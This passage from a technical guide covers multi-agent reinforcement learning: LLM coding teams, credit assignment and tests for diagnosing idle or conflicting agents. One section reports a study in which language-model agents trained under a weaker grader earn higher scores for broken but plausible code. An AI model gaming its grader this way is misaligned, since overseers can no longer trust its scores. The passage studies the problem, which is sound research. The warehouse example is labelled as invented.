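| One 7-billion model, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3-billion models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3-billion models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3-billion models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The version with several turns receives error messages and can correct its code, but the single model can't. The one-turn version is therefore the fairer comparison, and in it the team outperforms the single model only on problems that suit teamwork.

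The agents did not always share the work evenly. In some solutions, the helper function contained the core logic, and the main function only added a fallback or finishing touches. Liu and colleagues found that the main agent typically settled into such conservative roles, and they link this to a shortage of training problems that call for cooperation. Some HumanEval problems are too small to split, so the main function may only call the helper. The reward includes a bonus for using the helper, which can encourage this even when one agent would have been enough.

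M-GRPO and SHARP try to assign credit within the team. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes M-GRPO as a hierarchical version of GRPO and SHARP as a method that gives each agent credit based on Shapley values. With such credit, an agent may raise its own share at the team's expense. WebAgent-R1, a system for single agents that use the web, also uses the name M-GRPO for its own multi-turn version of GRPO.

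### When the grader is weaker than the team

Credit assignment may also affect how far a team exploits a flawed reward. In a student project at Stanford, Park, in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, trained three 8-billion-parameter agents to write code together. A weaker 3-billion model read their conversation and code and supplied the reward. It never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked. The experiment compared three ways of assigning credit:

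- Every agent receives the team's full reward.
- Each agent receives the difference its contribution makes to the grader's score, estimated by resampling that contribution while keeping the others fixed, as in COMA.
- The grader scores each agent's contribution directly.

The table shows results on 50 unseen problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five seeds, with standard errors.

| Credit rule | Share of problems solved | Grader's score | Gap |
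|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Full team reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Direct grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

With counterfactual credit, the grader's score almost matched the share of problems solved. With the other two rules, teams earned higher scores for code that worked less often. The difference in the gap between score and share solved is much larger than the noise, but counterfactual credit's lead over the full team reward in problems solved is only about one and a half standard errors. The grader was easy to exploit because it gave failed code an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.73 for working code.

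The reason for the difference is less certain. Park suggests that agents find it harder to game a reward tied to their real effect, but that effect is measured by the grader's score, which an agent can also raise with plausible but broken code. The update, as described, also multiplies each agent's credit by the team's advantage. If a contribution lowers the score in a below-average attempt, both numbers are negative, so their product is positive and the update would reinforce the harmful contribution. The result needs to be replicated with a clearer update rule and other pairs of models.

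Park found little free-riding. Replacing one trained team member with the original, untrained model changed the grader's score by at most 0.03. However, the untrained model can also write code, so this measures what the agent's training added, not how much work the agent did. A change near zero could also mean that no single agent mattered much. Removing an agent would test for free-riding more directly.

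## Finding out which failure a training run has

A stalled or collapsing return looks much the same whether an agent is learning from its teammates' luck, standing idle or undoing a teammate's progress. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) points out that you can't tell from a low team reward whether the agents made incompatible choices or one of them played poorly. As a shortcut for Q-learning teams, it suggests looking for situations where the agents' predictions of the team's return differ widely. But it warns that this comparison means little for the usual actor-critic teams, such as MAPPO's, whose agents share a critic.

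A PPO team therefore needs other tests. The five below assume sound baseline settings. They are best done in this order, but logging for the last should start with the first run.

### Repeat the run over seeds

We recommend training the team ten times with different random seeds and recording both the best and the final return of each run. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs, 32 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint and a 95% confidence interval around the mean. For comparisons across several tasks, they use the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores), with a confidence interval computed by resampling the runs.

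The protocol is well established, but the cause of each pattern of results is inferred. If every run settles at the same low return, the team may be stuck in a poor equilibrium, or the task may allow nothing better. If the returns form two groups, a better solution exists and some teams miss it. If each run's return keeps rising and falling, the updates are probably too large or conflict with each other.

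Three things can mislead here:

- The protocol scores the best policy from the whole of training, over 320 episodes, so the final return needs reporting as well.
- The choice of tasks can change the conclusion. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published StarCraft data on six of the original 14 maps, QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared.
- Differences between seeds can have ordinary causes. In *How to stabilize your runs in MARL*, identical settings gave very different results until the developer fixed the logging, randomised the starting states and tuned the rewards.

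### Replace agents one at a time, then in pairs

Take a saved team and replace one agent with an inactive policy for whole episodes, without any further training. Use the same starting conditions for every version. If $J$ is the team's return and $J_{-i}$ its return without agent $i$'s policy, the loss is

$$L_i = J - J_{-i}$$

A loss near zero means either the agent contributes nothing or a teammate covers for it. A negative loss means the agent does harm.

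Replacing pairs of agents as well can distinguish a useless agent from a backup. If the loss for a pair is much larger than $L_i + L_j$, each agent was covering for the other, which can't be seen from their separate losses. If it is much smaller, the team needed both agents to earn the same reward. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so in a large team it makes sense to start with pairs that include a suspect.

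Single replacements are an established test. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, compute a difference reward at every time step and average the results:

$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team reward and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward if agent $i$ does nothing at that step. The algorithm computes $r^t_{-i}$ by copying the simulator once per agent. In a foraging game where three agents had fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, the measure ranked them correctly. It also correlated strongly with Shapley values, which took about two hours to compute for a single step with 20 agents. Like other difference rewards, it misses delayed effects. Replacing the agent for whole episodes captures them.

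Replacing pairs is an inference from the same logic. Its closest published relative is the Shapley value.

An agent whose actions are replaced with "do nothing" can still block a corridor, and some simulators have no such action. The usual alternative is random actions. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) defines importance as the change in total reward when an agent's actions become random. But random actions can do damage, so an idle agent can look valuable just because it stayed out of the way. Both kinds of replacement also put the teammates in situations they may never have seen in training, so the drop in reward can overstate what the agent contributed.

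Unequal losses are not a failure in themselves. Mahjoub and colleagues did find that MAPPO's agents differed more in importance than MAA2C's on the foraging task where MAPPO did worse. But on the StarCraft map MMM2, the best policy sacrifices some marines early, so those marines should have low importance.

Counts of events such as conflicts between agents help explain the losses. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared pairs of algorithms on a task in which agents choose jobs and lose a turn if a teammate gets the same job. In 121 comparisons, the returns were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of these, one team's agents lost turns at least twice as often as the other's. A low count can also mean that agents are doing little. In a warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots blocked each other far less than IPPO's because they did so little, making only 0.12 deliveries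 per episode, against 2.7 for IPPO's. Conflicts can also be harmless. A penalty for choosing the same job reduced conflicts by up to 22% but changed the task return by less than 0.4%.

In a team of language models, blocking attention to a message gives a related measure of influence.

### Compare gradients from repeated batches

If an agent learns slowly, the cause may be a noisy gradient or a gradient that reliably points the wrong way. You can find out which by holding all policies fixed and collecting about 30 independent batches of the usual size. For each batch, you compute each agent's policy gradient as in the first pass of an update, but don't apply it. If the agents share a network, you compute a separate gradient from each agent's samples. For each agent, you then calculate the cosine similarity between its gradients from every pair of batches. The similarity is 1 if two gradients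 point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues did this for single-agent PPO in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), with ten gradients at a time, and *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) used 30. Kapoor and colleagues' variance measurements on MAPPO are closely related.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a formula that separates noise from bias. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

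$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The alignment $c$ is the similarity between the average estimate and the true gradient. Larger batches reduce the effect of $\nu$ but cannot raise an estimate's similarity to the true gradient above $c$. On a simulated cheetah, the formula matched measured similarities with a median error of 0.003, and $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps.

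The true gradient is usually unknown, but the same approximation gives the similarity $q$ between two independent batches:

$$q \approx \frac{1}{1+\nu/B}, \qquad \nu \approx B\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)$$

If batches of 64 episodes have an average similarity of 0.2, the noise scale is about 64 × 4 = 256 episodes. A batch of 256 episodes would raise the similarity to 0.5.

Two further calculations on the same data help to locate the problem. These are inferences from how PPO works, not established tests for teams:

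- Recompute the advantages with a counterfactual baseline. If the noise scale falls sharply, most of the noise came from the teammates' actions.
- Recompute them with $\lambda = 1$. If the average gradient now points in a clearly different direction, the critic is misleading the agent. This comparison needs plenty of data.

Low similarity doesn't prove that noise is limiting the team's learning. Ilyas and colleagues sometimes found zero or negative correlation while the agent's reward was still improving. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), the settings that performed better on a simulated arm had worse gradient estimates. Similarity also falls when a policy has finished learning, because the true gradient is then close to zero. High similarity can also be misleading. In the climbing game, even exact gradients point the wrong way.

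### Train one agent while the others stay fixed

One test is to restart training from a saved team with every policy frozen except one, and to repeat this for each agent. A control run starts from the same saved team and trains all the agents for the same number of environment steps. The frozen agents should still sample actions from their policies, because making them deterministic would remove noise as well as the effect of their learning. If the agents share a network, the learning agent needs its own copy first.

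If the return rises steadily with one learner but stalls or swings when everyone learns, simultaneous updating is the most likely cause. If the single learner stays idle, it may lack skill, its help may be worthless, or the team may be in a poor equilibrium. When the agents have the same observations and actions, replacing the idle agent with a copy of a competent teammate can narrow this down. If the return rises, the idle agent lacks a skill that the team could use. If it does not, extra help is of no use to the teammates as they currently behave.

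*AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023) proposes a version of the freezing test for simulated climate negotiations, retraining one country at a time while keeping the other trained agents frozen. If a country can improve its reward substantially, the agents had not reached an equilibrium. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) uses alternating updates as a training method, keeps only those that pass an acceptance check, and proves that this leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Using the freezing test to distinguish laziness from conflicting updates in a PPO team is an inference from the mechanisms.

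Freezing the teammates also gives the critic a steadier target, so an improvement may come from better predictions rather than from stopping the conflicting updates. One way to check is to freeze all the policies for several batches while the critic's predictions improve, then resume training them together. If the instability returns, the critic was probably not the main cause.

A failure to improve is weaker evidence than an improvement. PPO may miss a better policy that exists, so each learner needs to be trained with several seeds. The test also can't detect improvements that require two agents to change together. Freezing all but two agents would reveal some of these, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with team size.

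### Track how far the policies move

After the last pass of every update, record three things on the batch just used:

- each agent's policy change, measured by total variation distance or KL divergence
- the joint probability ratio
- the team's return before and after the update.

You can detect reversals by recording each agent's action probabilities on a fixed set of test observations after every update and comparing successive changes. In the game where exactly one agent should act, each change was the exact opposite of the last. If several agents repeatedly reverse their changes while the return swings, they are probably undoing each other's progress.

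Published experiments support the measurements of policy change, but the check for reversals is an inference. Sun and colleagues recorded ratios above 1.2 for a team of five with a clipping range of 0.1, and up to 1.6 with a range of 0.3. At a range of 0.1, the summed policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. They suggest ranges such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03 for teams of 10 and 27, but found that 0.01 could make the steps too small for teams of five and eight. In the two larger teams, clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio at the same setting.

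In a big team, many small changes can produce a large joint ratio, so a large ratio alone does not prove a conflict. A conflict is more likely if the return tends to fall after the largest changes.

Small policy changes don't prove that training has succeeded either, because an idle agent's policy also hardly changes. In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) treat trading agents as close to equilibrium once further updates barely change their behaviour, but they don't claim that this establishes a Nash equilibrium.

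### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, three identical warehouse robots, A, B and C, train with MAPPO and separate networks. The team reward is the number of deliveries, and no robot has private penalties. Eight of ten runs end with one robot idle and the team making 12 deliveries per episode. In the other two, all three robots work and the team makes 17.

The mean is 13.0, with a 95% interval from 11.5 to 14.5, but no run ended near 13. The interquartile mean is 12.0 and does not reflect the two successes. Only a plot of the individual runs shows that the team can do better with three active robots.

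The remaining tests use a saved team in which C is idle. Each replacement result is an average over 320 episodes.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Replace one robot with an inactive one | Loss of 6.2 for A, 5.8 for B and 0.0 for C |
| Replace C with a random policy | Loss of 0.5 |
| Replace two robots with inactive ones | Loss of 12.0 for A and B, 6.2 for A and C, 5.8 for B and C |
| Compare 30 batches of 64 episodes | Average similarity of 0.5 for A and B, 0.1 for C |
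| Train only C, with five seeds | C stays idle and the team makes 12 deliveries |
| Put a copy of A's policy in C's place | The team makes 16.8 deliveries |
| Track policy changes | Joint ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 in 95% of samples, with no regular reversals |

Robot C contributes nothing to the team's reward. It isn't a backup for A either, since removing both lowers the reward no more than removing A alone. The reward drops by 0.5 when C acts at random because its random movements get in the other robots' way.

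The gradient test could easily lead to the wrong remedy. C's noise scale is 64 × 9 = 576 episodes, so a batch nine times as large would raise the similarity between its batch gradients to 0.5. But if C's average gradient over all 1,920 episodes makes it less likely to fetch a shelf, even with $\lambda = 1$, a larger batch or a counterfactual baseline would teach C to stay idle more reliably.

Conflicting updates are also unlikely, since C stays idle when it is the only learner and the joint ratio stays close to 1. The test with the copy of A shows that a skilled third robot would add almost five deliveries, so C is a beginner whose clumsy attempts currently do more harm than good.

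The results favour using one shared network with a label for each robot, so that C can learn from A's and B's experience. This requires a new set of training runs and may make it harder for the robots to specialise. If it fails, C could practise alone before training with the others. Training ten new teams would test the remedy. At least eight would have to end with three active robots for the improvement over the earlier two in ten to be statistically significant at the 5% level (by Fisher's exact test).

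### From symptom to remedy

The table combines the test results with the remedies from earlier sections. Experiments support most of the remedies individually, but the match between symptoms and causes is largely an inference.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients differ widely between batches, and a counterfactual baseline makes them agree better | Noise from teammates' actions | Larger batches, then a counterfactual baseline in PPO | More simulation per update; an extra network for the baseline |
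| Gradients agree, but their average changes direction with $\lambda = 1$ | Biased critic | Better critic inputs, then a higher $\lambda$ | More engineering; noisier advantages |
| Removing an agent costs nothing, but a skilled copy in its place raises the return | Agent that never learned its part | Shared network with role labels, or separate practice | Less specialisation, or an extra training stage |
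| An agent is idle and pays its own penalties for effort | Free-riding | Share the penalties across the team | More noise in each agent's reward |
| Removing either of two agents costs little, but removing both costs a lot | Agents that cover for each other | None if a backup is useful; otherwise role labels | Little, though separate roles may remove the backup |
| The return rises with one learner but swings when all learn, and policy changes keep reversing | Conflicting updates | Fewer passes and a narrower clipping range, then sequential updates | Slower learning; more computing time per update |
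| Training is steady, no agent can improve alone, and a better joint plan is known | Poor equilibrium | Optimistic updates | Slower early learning; a risk of favouring gambles if rewards are random |
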